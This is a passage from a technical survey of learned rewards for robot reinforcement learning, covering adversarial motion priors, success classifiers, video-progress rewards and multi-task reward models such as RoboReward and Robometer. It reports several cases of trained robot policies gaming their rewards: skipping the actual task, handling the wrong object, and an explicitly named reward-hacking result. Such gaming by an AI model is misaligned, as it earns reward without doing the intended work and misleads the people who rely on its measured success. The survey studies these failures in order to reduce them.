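A related problem is *saturation*, in which the discriminator separates the two kinds of motion so easily that its output stops being informative. With GAIL's formula, a step with $D$ at 0.001 gets a reward of about 0.001. If the agent improves enough to double $D$, the reward rises by only about 0.001, a change that random variation in training can easily hide.

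*PDM*, a 2026 paper on legged robots, traces part of the problem to errors in the clips, such as the sliding or sinking feet that can result from transferring human motion to a robot's body. The robot can't reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can rely mostly on them to recognise the clips, and the reward then hardly improves when the robot walks better.

Parallel-policy distribution matching (PDM) trains two policies side by side in the same simulator. The first follows the clips using a tracking reward. The second does the task, such as climbing onto a box, and is the only one that runs on the real robot. The discriminator compares the motion of these two policies and does not use the original clips. Both sets of motion obey the same simulated physics, so the discriminator can no longer use sliding feet to tell them apart. Both policies also add random noise to their actions, which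 makes the examples more varied and harder to distinguish.

The researchers compared PDM with AMP on 12 clips across three simulated bodies. PDM's discriminator separated its two sources of motion less sharply than AMP's on all 12, but PDM tracked the motion more accurately on only seven. A third method, which trained AMP on the recorded motion of a finished tracking policy, was the most accurate on the cartwheels and kick combinations. Training on motion that the robot can physically perform therefore seems to help most with difficult movements. The original running and walking clips were already within the robot's abilities.

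The amount of noise also matters. In a test on a running clip, the task policy's error was lowest when the noise in the tracking policy's actions had a standard deviation of 0.03. At 0.1, the tracking policy never completed the run, so it no longer provided good examples.

The strongest results for PDM come from tasks where the robot has to depart from the recording. After training with a reference motion for a 40-centimetre platform, a real humanoid 1.5 metres tall climbed onto a 56-centimetre one without a sensor to measure the platform's height. It also learned to get up from the floor and to do a forward flip. With the same simple task rewards, AMP failed at these tasks in simulation. When trying to get up, its robot got stuck bent over with its head on the floor. The PDM researchers deliberately kept the task rewards minimal, and AMP did learn to walk and climb stairs when they added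 more terms.

PDM still needs a hand-written reward for the tracking policy. Training both policies also makes each round take 1.5 to 2 times as long.

Another common failure is *mode collapse*, in which the agent reproduces only some of the demonstrated movements. The discriminator gives extra reward for a neglected movement, as it did for the rim grip in the cup example, which should correct the problem. But the agent earns that reward only by performing the movement, and an untrained character that attempts a flip will probably fall. PDM reduces mode collapse but doesn't eliminate it. Its flip policy sometimes drifted towards just moving forward and often skipped parts of the recorded motion.

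One remedy is to give the policy an extra input and train it so that different values of that input produce recognisably different movements, as in ASE, a 2022 method that *MimicKit* includes. *PDM* describes several other approaches from 2026. Some correct the clips with a physics model before training, some apply the style reward only where it doesn't conflict with the task, and one adjusts the policy updates so that imitation can't undo progress on the task.

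### What current humanoid robots use

Most of the humanoid systems that *PDM* reviews still learn to follow recorded motions using hand-written frame-by-frame rewards like *DeepMimic*'s. These include OmniH2O (2024) and the 2025 systems BeyondMimic, GMT and TWIST. *PDM*'s own tracking policy uses a similar reward, a weighted sum of six exponential terms for the positions, rotations and speeds of the robot's body. The real-robot experiments added up to nine penalties for things like sliding feet and high torques. In the term for the pelvis's position, an error of 30 centimetres scores 0.37.

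Discriminators are more common when the robot needs to move naturally without following a particular clip. BFM-Zero, a 2026 system for controlling a real humanoid's whole body, uses a discriminator to keep its movements close to a library of human motion while the robot pursues other goals.

Results on large motion collections help explain why written tracking rewards have lasted. On about 47 minutes of dance, Zhang and colleagues measured an average position error of 0.045 metres with the written reward and 0.044 with ADD. On a larger, 90-minute collection, the errors were 0.029 and 0.028. ADD's movements were smoother, with joint-speed errors about 23% lower on both, but training took 5 days instead of 3.5 on the dances and 10 days instead of 7 on the larger collection. A team that already has a well-tuned tracking reward would gain little accuracy by switching to ADD. ADD is more useful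 for a new robot, for which nobody has found good reward weights yet.

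## Learning a reward from pictures of success and from video

A discriminator compares the agent's whole movement with a demonstrator's, but for a job like putting a cup on a shelf, only the result matters. Pictures of the finished job may then be enough to train a success classifier. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers worked out how to use such a classifier as a reward, and many robots still learn this way.

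### From a classifier to a reward

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the basic recipe. A person collects images and labels each one a success or a failure. The network learns to output $p(s)$, the probability that image $s$ shows a success, and the reward is its logarithm:

$$r(s)=\log p(s)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.01 when the cup is on the table, 0.2 when the gripper holds it in front of the shelf, and 0.95 when it stands on the shelf. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −4.6, −1.6 and −0.05. The logarithm magnifies differences between low probabilities, so the robot gets useful feedback early on, as long as the probability rises gradually. Because the reward is never positive, the robot can't accumulate reward by staying near the goal, as it could with the image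 reward $e^{-D}$.

Unlike a single target image, a classifier can accept several different outcomes. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to slide a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The success pictures showed the book in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever slot was nearest.

### Images the classifier wrongly accepts

Suppose all the success pictures show the cup on the shelf with the arm raised beside it, and the failures come from random movements that rarely lift the arm that high. The classifier can separate the two sets by checking whether the arm is up. A robot trained on this reward may learn to raise an empty gripper. Testing the classifier on more images from the same two sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

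*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposes to remedy this by retraining the classifier throughout practice, using images from the agent's own attempts as examples of failure. If the robot starts raising an empty gripper, the program adds images of that to the failures, and the reward for it drops.

The table compares VICE with a fixed classifier whose examples of failure came from random behaviour. It gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The last column is for an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region.

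| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a goal 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The crawling agent made little progress toward its goal with the fixed classifier. VICE even outperformed the true signal on two tasks, probably because the true signal is sparse, while the classifier's output changes gradually.

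Labeling everything the agent does as a failure mislabels some real successes, but the classifier can still distinguish them from false ones because only real successes also appear among the examples. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success pictures and images from the agent, and a fifth of the agent's images show the cup on the shelf. The classifier's best estimate of success for such an image is 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Even if all the agent's images show success, the estimate falls only to 0.5, while the estimate for an empty raised gripper is close to 0. VICE also uses AIRL's form of discriminator, which still contains a usable reward when the output settles at 0.5.

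This reasoning holds only if the examples cover the different ways of succeeding, so VICE needs many of them. If every example of success shows the cup's handle on the left, a cup with its handle on the right appears only among the failures, and the classifier learns to reject it.

### Asking a person about selected images

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of success pictures to 80 per task by having a person occasionally check whether an image showed success. Each time, the program selected the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the previous check. If the person confirmed the success, the program added the image to the success examples; otherwise the image stayed among the failures.

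The researchers found that a more common strategy, asking about the images the classifier is least certain of, didn't work very well. The classifier has to avoid giving high rewards to failures, and those mistakes are always among the highest-scoring images. It doesn't have to be accurate everywhere.

They also trained the classifier on blends of two images, a technique called *mixup*. A blend of 70% success picture and 30% failure picture gets the label 0.7, which encourages the output to change gradually. Mixup helped a lot on two of three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

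A real robot arm then learned three tasks using only camera images. The table shows success rates over ten test attempts with both remedies, each remedy alone, and neither.

| Task | Practice | Questions | Both remedies | Questions only | Agent's images only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
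| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the smaller differences precisely, but the fixed classifier failed every time. The combination also did best in the simulated tests, which used five training runs per method, and opened a cabinet door nearly 100% of the time.

For the cloth-draping task, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to its final position. With this reward, the gripper went straight there without draping the cloth over the box.

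The mug task needed only 25 answers over about 6,200 steps of practice. Still, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that answering around 50 questions per training run is a burden, and that their method learns each new task from scratch.

### Five pictures for a new task

Related tasks often have a lot in common. When a robot arranges objects on a table, for example, the objects' relative positions usually matter and the position of the arm doesn't. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, used this similarity between tasks to learn a success classifier for a new task from five pictures of success and none of failure.

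Their method is a form of *meta-learning*, which means training a network so that it can learn new tasks quickly. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a small update on the five pictures produces a good classifier:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathcal{L}\big(1,f(o_k;\theta)\big)$$

Here $o_k$ is one of the pictures, $f$ is the classifier's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for differing from the correct label of 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. To find $\theta$, the program trains on earlier tasks. It takes five successes from one task, makes the update, and tests the new classifier on that task's other successes and failures. It then changes $\theta$ to reduce the errors.

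The five pictures are only a small part of the data. To have a real robot arrange objects, Xie and colleagues first collected 5,490 images covering 122 tasks, with about 25 successes and 45 failures per task.

They tested the method on nine object-finding tasks in a simulated 3D environment, with five trials of each. A person judged whether the agent had reached the right object.

| Reward from five success pictures | Success rate |
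|---|---|
| Distance in pixels | 33.0% |
| Distance in an autoencoder's latent space | 44.0% |
| Meta-learned classifier | 77.8% |

The classifier did much better than either distance, though the target objects had also appeared in its training data, in other combinations.

In another test, a simulated gripper had to arrange a rope into 30 shapes. The median error was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.16 with a reward based on the rope's true position. To limit false positives, Xie and colleagues gave no reward unless the predicted probability was above a threshold. Even so, in most of the tasks with poor results, the policy had learned to score well on the classifier without making the right shape. The researchers suggested retraining the classifier on such failures, as VICE does.

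### Goals from outside the agent's world

All these pictures show the agent's own surroundings. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) wanted to let people give a goal in another form, such as a hand sign or a spoken command. The 2016 *Perceptual Reward Functions* had compared images using hand-chosen features, but edges couldn't be used to match a hand sign to a blue room. So Edwards and colleagues trained a network to learn the connection from pairs of images.

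In one task, an agent moved around a maze with up to three coloured rooms. The goal was either a photograph of the sign-language letter for a colour or a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of a voice saying "Go to the blue room". In the other task, an agent played notes on a simulated piano, and the goal was a tune, given either as sheet music or as a spectrogram of a guitar playing it.

Each training pair consisted of an image of a completed goal in the agent's world, $G_i$, and its counterpart in the other form, $\hat G_i$. Two networks with the same design but separate weights turned the images into lists of numbers, $\Phi(G_i)$ and $\hat\Phi(\hat G_i)$. The reward was the dot product of the lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

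$$R(G_i,\hat G_i)=\Phi(G_i)^{\top}\hat\Phi(\hat G_i)$$

Training used a *ranking loss*, which compares a matching pair with two mismatched ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\,R(G_j,\hat G_i)-R(G_i,\hat G_i)+1\big)+\max\big(0,\,R(G_i,\hat G_j)-R(G_i,\hat G_i)+1\big)$$

Suppose the blue room scores 3 with the sign for B, the green room scores 2.5 with the same sign, and the blue room scores 1 with the sign for G. The first term is 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, and the second is 0 because 1 − 3 + 1 is negative. Training keeps pushing the first two scores apart until the blue room scores at least 1 higher than the green room. A person can then set a new goal with one picture, without a new reward.

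Edwards and colleagues tested the rewards on 5,000 new pairs by checking whether each completed goal scored highest with its correct counterpart.

| Form of the goal | Correct matches | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sign (maze) | 98.0% | 34.2% |
| Spoken command (maze) | 98.6% | 34.2% |
| Guitar recording (piano) | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| Sheet music (piano) | 88.8% | 0.2% |

They then trained agents in two new mazes. The spoken-command reward worked well in both, but the hand-sign reward produced a good policy in only one, despite its 98% accuracy.

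A map of the rewards showed that the hand-sign reward was highest in the correct room but also moderate in the hallways. An agent that already gets some reward in a hallway may settle there before it discovers the room. Edwards and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

The accuracy test couldn't have revealed this problem, because every image in it showed a completed goal. It tested whether the blue room goes with B or G, but the agent also needs a higher reward in the blue room than in the hallway outside it. The training pairs left out hallways too. Edwards and colleagues proposed adding random states to the training data, and a year later VICE did something similar with the agent's own states.

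### Finding the steps in a video

A video also shows the stages on the way to the goal, so it can provide a denser reward. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) learned such a reward from about a dozen videos per task. That is too few to train an image network from scratch, so they used one that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs.

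The method has three parts:

1. The program splits each video into a chosen number of steps, placing the cuts so that the frames within each step have similar network features.
2. It trains a simple classifier to recognise each step from those features.
3. It adds up the classifiers' outputs, with each step counting twice as much as the one before. The starting step earns nothing.

The researchers used 11 videos in all to test the reward on a real robot arm that had to open a door. Some of the rewards came only from videos of people opening doors by hand. The robot reached a 100% success rate within 11 rounds of ten attempts, about as quickly as it did with a reward from a motion sensor on the door handle.

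This worked even though the step classifiers were fairly inaccurate. On test videos of doors, the overlap between their steps and those a person had marked was 75% for two steps and 54% for three. But the robot also started practice from a motion that a person had physically guided its arm through, which opened the door about 10% of the time. This gave the robot less opportunity to find odd behaviour that the classifiers would wrongly reward.

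The researchers also learned a reward for pouring but didn't train a robot on it. In one test video, the reward stayed flat while someone filled a glass, probably because the liquid and the glass were both transparent.

### Ranking frames by time

In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) did not divide the video into steps. They assumed that a good demonstration always makes progress, so a later frame should score higher than an earlier one. The video already provides this order, whereas T-REX needs a separate ranking of whole attempts.

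A network gives each frame $s$ a score $u(s)$, and training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to make the later frame of each pair the likely winner. Setting the score of the first frame to 0 gives a measure of progress between 0 and 1:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}$$

Since the network trains only on successful videos, its scores elsewhere can be badly wrong. In a simple maze, Yang and colleagues found high scores in areas the demonstrator had never visited, and moving towards the highest scores didn't always lead to the goal. They therefore added a discriminator $D$ like GAIL's, which judges single frames:

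$$r(s)=\log p(s)+\alpha\log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward discourages leaving the demonstrated path. Suppose a cup on its way around the edge of the shelf has a progress score of 0.6, and a cup pressed against the underside has 0.9 because it looks close to its destination. The progress score alone favours the second position. If $D$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and $\alpha$ is 1, the rewards are −0.51 and −2.30, so the full reward favours going around the edge.

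In simulation, the combined reward clearly beat the other methods on four of eight manipulation tasks, roughly tied with the best of them on two, and did worse than the best on two. The researchers also compared it with GAIL on a real robot arm:

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Final distance | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Push an object | Final distance | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
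| Push around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Open a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweep objects off a table | Objects left | 0% | 60% |
| Draw | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

GAIL has no progress score, so the large difference on the last four tasks suggests that the score helps most when a robot is unlikely to succeed by chance.

The assumption of steady progress doesn't suit every task. If someone opens a cupboard, puts a cup inside and closes the door, the first and last frames may look identical, and a score computed from single images would then be the same for both. Yang and colleagues list other limitations, including that each task needs its own reward and that the discriminator is sensitive to changes in the background.

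### What later systems kept

The plain success classifier has lasted best. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one for nearly every task in their HIL-SERL system. Each classifier typically used 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect. The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting computer memory and assembling a shelf. Because people also guided the robots, the classifier only had to recognise the finished task.

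These classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images, but a robot produces many images. If a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of failed frames and its errors are independent, a failed 100-step attempt has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples of such errors where necessary. *PAKT* (2026) deliberately includes near misses, such as an only partly inserted memory module, among about 3,000 failure images per task.

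Other methods keep correcting the classifier during practice, as VICE and the method of Singh and colleagues did. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) retrains it whenever a person corrects a label. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add an image to the success examples only when a person confirms it, and treat the rest as provisional failures. Their classifier must also give a probability above 0.95 on two frames in a row before the robot gets a reward.

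The scene changed twice while a robot learned to push a piece of candy. By the end, the updated classifier agreed with the human confirmations about 96% of the time, compared with about 46% for a fixed one. These figures measure agreement with the training labels, which can differ from true success because a success that nobody confirmed counts as a failure.

Errors also matter when a robot practises in video generated by a world model. *GroundedDream* (2026) scores such practice with success classifiers. In a test on 500 simulator videos, the classifiers judged 468 correctly. They missed only 8 of 276 successes but accepted 24 of 224 failures (11%), which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

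Researchers have also continued to use the order of video frames to learn how to measure progress. *TimeRewarder* (2025) predicts how far apart in time two frames of a video are, and rewards the robot for each step that makes progress. In *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), a vision-language model ranks recent frames by apparent progress, and the robot gets a higher reward the more closely that ranking matches the frames' true order.

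General-purpose reward models judge many tasks from written instructions, so a new task doesn't require a new classifier, but agents can still exploit the models' errors. *CriticHack* (2026) tested two of these models on a drawer task and found that training with them made robots more likely to succeed but also more likely to move the wrong object.

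## Reward models trained on many robot tasks

A success classifier trained on placing cups on shelves can't judge whether a towel is folded. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained reward models that each cover many tasks. Such a model takes a written instruction and a video of the robot's attempt so far, and returns a progress score, a judgment of whether the task is complete, or both. To set a new task, the engineer writes a new instruction and keeps the same model.

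Most of these models start from a vision-language model, which already connects words like "cup" and "shelf" with what a picture shows. Developers then train it further on robot videos with progress labels. The public collection Open X-Embodiment has about a million robot demonstrations. But these demonstrations show successes and don't include a score for each frame, so every system needs a way to produce labels and examples of failure.

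### Elapsed time as progress

The easiest label to produce is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. In a successful recording with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used these labels for about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment and about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace.

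Labels of this kind only rise, but a robot in training often undoes its own progress. ReWiND creates examples of such setbacks by playing parts of videos backwards. Suppose a 10-frame video shows a gripper closing around a cup at frame 6. The program keeps frames 1 to 6 and then adds frames 5, 4 and 3, so the gripper seems to let go of the cup and back away. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The program also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and labels every frame of those 0, so that the model doesn't reward a robot for doing the wrong task well.

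To test the rewinding, Zhang and colleagues had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at simulated tasks that were new to it. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, but fell to 0.56 when they trained the model without rewound videos.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also relied on time order in videos, which came from 24 sources. They trained three separate models: one picks the more advanced of two frames, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one classifies the task as complete or incomplete. In simulation, policies trained with any of the three rewards outperformed a cloned policy, and the progress reward helped most.

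The progress scores were rough, with an average error of 0.302 against the time labels. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels. The model wasn't necessarily bad at recognising progress, because elapsed time is a poor measure of it.

### A stalled robot that scores like a successful one

Suppose every demonstration of putting a cup on a shelf lasts 20 seconds, and the cup reaches the edge of the shelf after 10. A model can fit the time labels by learning what each stage looks like or by estimating how long the video has been running. If a robot then brings the cup to the edge in 10 seconds and spends the next 10 with it jammed against the underside of the shelf, a model that relies on running time will still score those last 10 seconds as progress.

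| Time | Correct progress of the stalled robot | Score from a model that tracks time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 seconds | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 seconds | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With one reward per second, the stalled robot earns 0.55 + 0.60 + … + 1.00 = 7.75 over the last ten seconds, whereas correct scores would give it 5. A robot that shelved the cup in that time would also earn 7.75, so training gives the stalled robot no incentive to free the cup.

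Developers try to withhold timing information from the model. ReWiND's network receives a marker for the first frame but no position numbers for the others. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing numbers, the scores followed time more closely on successful videos (the correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85), but the measure of how well they ranked good and bad attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Hiding the clock doesn't correct the labels. If one person grasps the cup 4 seconds into a 20-second recording and another fumbles and grasps it after 10, the same picture gets the labels 0.2 and 0.5. A model that minimises squared error will predict their average, 0.35, which reflects how fast the people worked. The labels also keep rising while the second person fumbles without making progress.

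### New instructions for old videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows complete success at that task, partial success at "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did pick up the pepper, and complete failure at cleaning the pot. A series of language-model calls writes the new instructions, and a further check discards those whose score doesn't fit the video. *RoboReward* also cuts successful videos short, so that the robot appears to stop before finishing.

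The model gives each whole attempt one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for a final state that meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after simulation experiments in which policies learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a learned yes-or-no verdict. Using five grades instead of a continuous score made little difference.

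The two models have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 45,072 examples. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the test set was 1.45 grades instead of 0.845, even though its training data still included real failures from one type of robot.

### Comparing whole attempts

Real failures are hard to label frame by frame, because a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. But it is easy to tell that such an attempt was worse than a successful one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures without progress labels.

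Robometer learns to predict three things at once: elapsed-time progress in successful recordings, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos shows the task done better. The two videos may be a success and a failure, a video and its rewound version, or videos of different tasks. The program always takes eight frames from each video, so the model can't judge quality by length.

The model predicts the comparison with a separate output, instead of deriving it from the progress scores as a Bradley-Terry model would. Training on comparisons can therefore improve the progress scores only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. On videos from robots and rooms outside the training data, training on progress alone gave a rank agreement of 0.31 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding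 real failures raised it to 0.64. On successful videos, the correlation between score and time hardly changed (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Learning from successes alone

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores the robot's latest movement instead of its current state, because some mistakes don't correspond to any stage of a successful attempt. For example, a robot that has spilled the water it was carrying isn't 40% or 70% of the way through the job.

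Their model trains only on successful robot recordings and videos of people. From the instruction and the last few images, it predicts how the scene's position in a latent space would change over the next half second of a successful attempt. The program then compares the predicted change with the actual one:

$$r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

Here $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. $m$ is the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one.

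| Movement over half a second | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Almost none | 0 | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| As far as predicted, but backwards | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The robot with the jammed cup would now lose reward for as long as it stayed stuck. In a set of rated real attempts at 40 tasks, the reward was below its neutral level on 74.5% of the steps in poor attempts, compared with 41.3% for Robometer. The model predicts only one continuation, so a robot that takes a different but equally good route could also lose reward.

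### Reading a reward from an untrained model

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the reward training altogether. They show an ordinary vision-language model the video so far, state that it shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

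This has the same form as a success classifier's reward, but nobody has to collect examples of success.

An earlier method, GVL, prompts the model to write a percentage for each frame. When both methods used Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GVL's percentages had a rank correlation of 0.32 with time on successful videos, compared with 0.94 for TOPReward's scores. The model apparently had information about the task that its written percentages did not capture.

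It is unclear how TOPReward, which needs no training, compares with a trained reward model such as Robometer. Chen and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer on their own benchmark. Liang and colleagues, using a slightly different correlation measure, found 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer on the Robometer team's test videos. The wording and format of the prompt may explain part of the discrepancy, since Chen and colleagues found that presenting the question as a chat message can make the scores much worse.

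### Twenty-two models on one benchmark

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. Each model graded the attempts in the videos from 1 to 5. The table shows, for some of the models, the average difference between their grades and the reference grades, all of which a person had checked. RoboArena is the part of the test with real attempts by robot policies.

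| Model | All datasets | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The larger RoboReward model is a further-trained version of the Qwen3-VL model in the table. The extra training reduced the error by 0.227 grades overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The other datasets consist of successful recordings that Lee and colleagues relabelled or cut short in the same way as the training data, so RoboReward's results on them probably overstate its accuracy somewhat.

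Errors also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. RoboReward's best model was off by 1.394 grades on a dataset from a two-armed robot in Tokyo. On a Stanford dataset its error was 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An engineer would have to check the model on a particular robot before relying on it there.

### Robots trained on these rewards

Three of the teams had real robots practise with their reward models. All the robots started with a policy that occasionally succeeded. RoboReward and Robometer used DSRL, which steers an existing policy by choosing the random noise it starts from, without changing the policy.

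| Reward and task | Practice | Success before | Success after | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, average of five tasks with two arms | 1 hour | 12% | 68% | An earlier video reward model: 10% |
| RoboReward, move a toy monkey onto a towel | 6,000 steps | 5% | 50% | Human: 75% |
| RoboReward, open a drawer | 6,000 steps | 10% | 80% | Human: 90% |
| Robometer, one-stage task | 10,000 steps (up to 45 minutes) | 20% | 85% | RoboReward: 55% |
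| Robometer, two-stage task | 10,000 steps | 20% | 70% | RoboReward: 20% |

RoboReward's tests are the only ones in the table that include a human-given reward for comparison. A person gave 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and the robot succeeded more often when trained on these rewards than on RoboReward's finer scale. Out of 20 test attempts per result, the gap was five successes on the monkey task but only two on the drawer task. Lee and colleagues also trained the robot with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. Gemini's benchmark error was 0.906, about a quarter of a grade worse than RoboReward's, but the robot trained with its grades succeeded in only 10% of attempts on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task.

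In the Robometer tests, RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. The program then ended the attempt as a success, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake. These tests used the smaller of the two RoboReward models, which is less accurate on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so the larger one might have done better.

How much work such a reward saves depends on what else people have to do. No attempt in the RoboReward tests lasted more than 70 steps, so 6,000 steps meant at least 86 attempts. Answering yes or no after each one takes little effort. With ReWiND, a person still signalled each success, because someone had to put the objects back after every attempt anyway. Robometer detected success automatically, but people still reset the scene. The reward would save more work if the robot could reset its own workspace, or if one person looked after many robots.

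According to Chen and colleagues, π\*0.6, the policy that the company Physical Intelligence improved through practice on real robots in 2025, also relies on people to label the outcome of each attempt. Liang and colleagues note that a learned value function estimates the distance to the goal during the attempt. This provides feedback on progress, which the outcome label lacks.

A reward model can also score existing recordings. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations and 50 attempts by a cloned policy for each of four difficult tasks, including putting a package in a bag. They used Dream2Reward to score every step and trained a separate network on those scores to guide the policy's actions. In 200 test attempts per method, the success rate rose from 17% with the cloned policy alone to 34.5% with Dream2Reward's scores and 28% with Robometer's. The improvement over cloning is clear,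 but the difference between the two reward models is only 13 successes and could be due to chance.

Dream2Reward also describes a simulated test in which a robot had to close a microwave. The policy was saved at regular intervals, and the 20% of saved versions with the highest learned reward were selected. All of these closed the microwave when the reward came from Dream2Reward, but almost none did when it came from Robo-Dopamine, an earlier progress model. The Robo-Dopamine result is a clear case of reward hacking.

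### Errors and recovery

Two methods from late 2026 replace elapsed time with labels that fall when the robot moves further from completing the task. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used large multimodal models to write a scoring guide for each task and then score every frame by it. The score stays level when the robot stalls and can return to 0 when it drops an object. *Yuheng* labelled 16,321 recordings this way, less than a sixtieth of Robometer's number.

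Yuheng also needs more than a sentence for a new task. The user supplies a few frames from one successful demonstration and gives each a progress value. For a new image, the model outputs a probability $\pi_i$ for each reference frame, and the score is the average of the frames' values $p_i$, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\hat p=\sum_i\pi_i\,p_i$$

If the model gives 70% to a frame with the value 0.66 and 30% to one with 0.33, progress is 0.56. The demonstration can be a short video of a human hand. With one video of someone putting a cucumber in a crate, Yuheng gave 97.6% to a gripper that completed the task and 1.1% to a robot hand that had dropped the cucumber.

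The user chooses the values. In a drawer-closing task, changing the middle frame's value from 20% to 60% moved the score for the same image from 20.3% to 59.9%. This is convenient, but it means a person again chooses how much each stage of a task is worth.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 model configurations on 1,101 recordings of 90 unseen tasks. About 60% of the recordings showed unsuccessful attempts. "Agreement" in the table combines how often a model correctly ordered two moments, from the same attempt or from two different ones, and how often it placed the final result in the correct third of the scale.

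| Model | Agreement | Average error, successful attempts | Average error, unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7% | 9.3 points | 10.2 points |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 9.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 73.3% | 11.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Robometer | 63.5% | 18.9 points | 26.2 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 61.3% | 15.5 points | 20.9 points |

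In one recording, a robot lifts a fork and then drops it outside the box it was meant for. The correct score falls from 70% to 0% in a single frame. Yuheng's score falls from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's is 71% after the drop.

GPT-6-Astra's result suggests that general models have caught up with specialised ones since January. However, GPT-6-Astra and Yuheng received the same reference frames, while Robometer and RoboReward received only the instruction. Yuheng had a further advantage because the reference scores came from the same labelling process as its training data, although people checked those scores.

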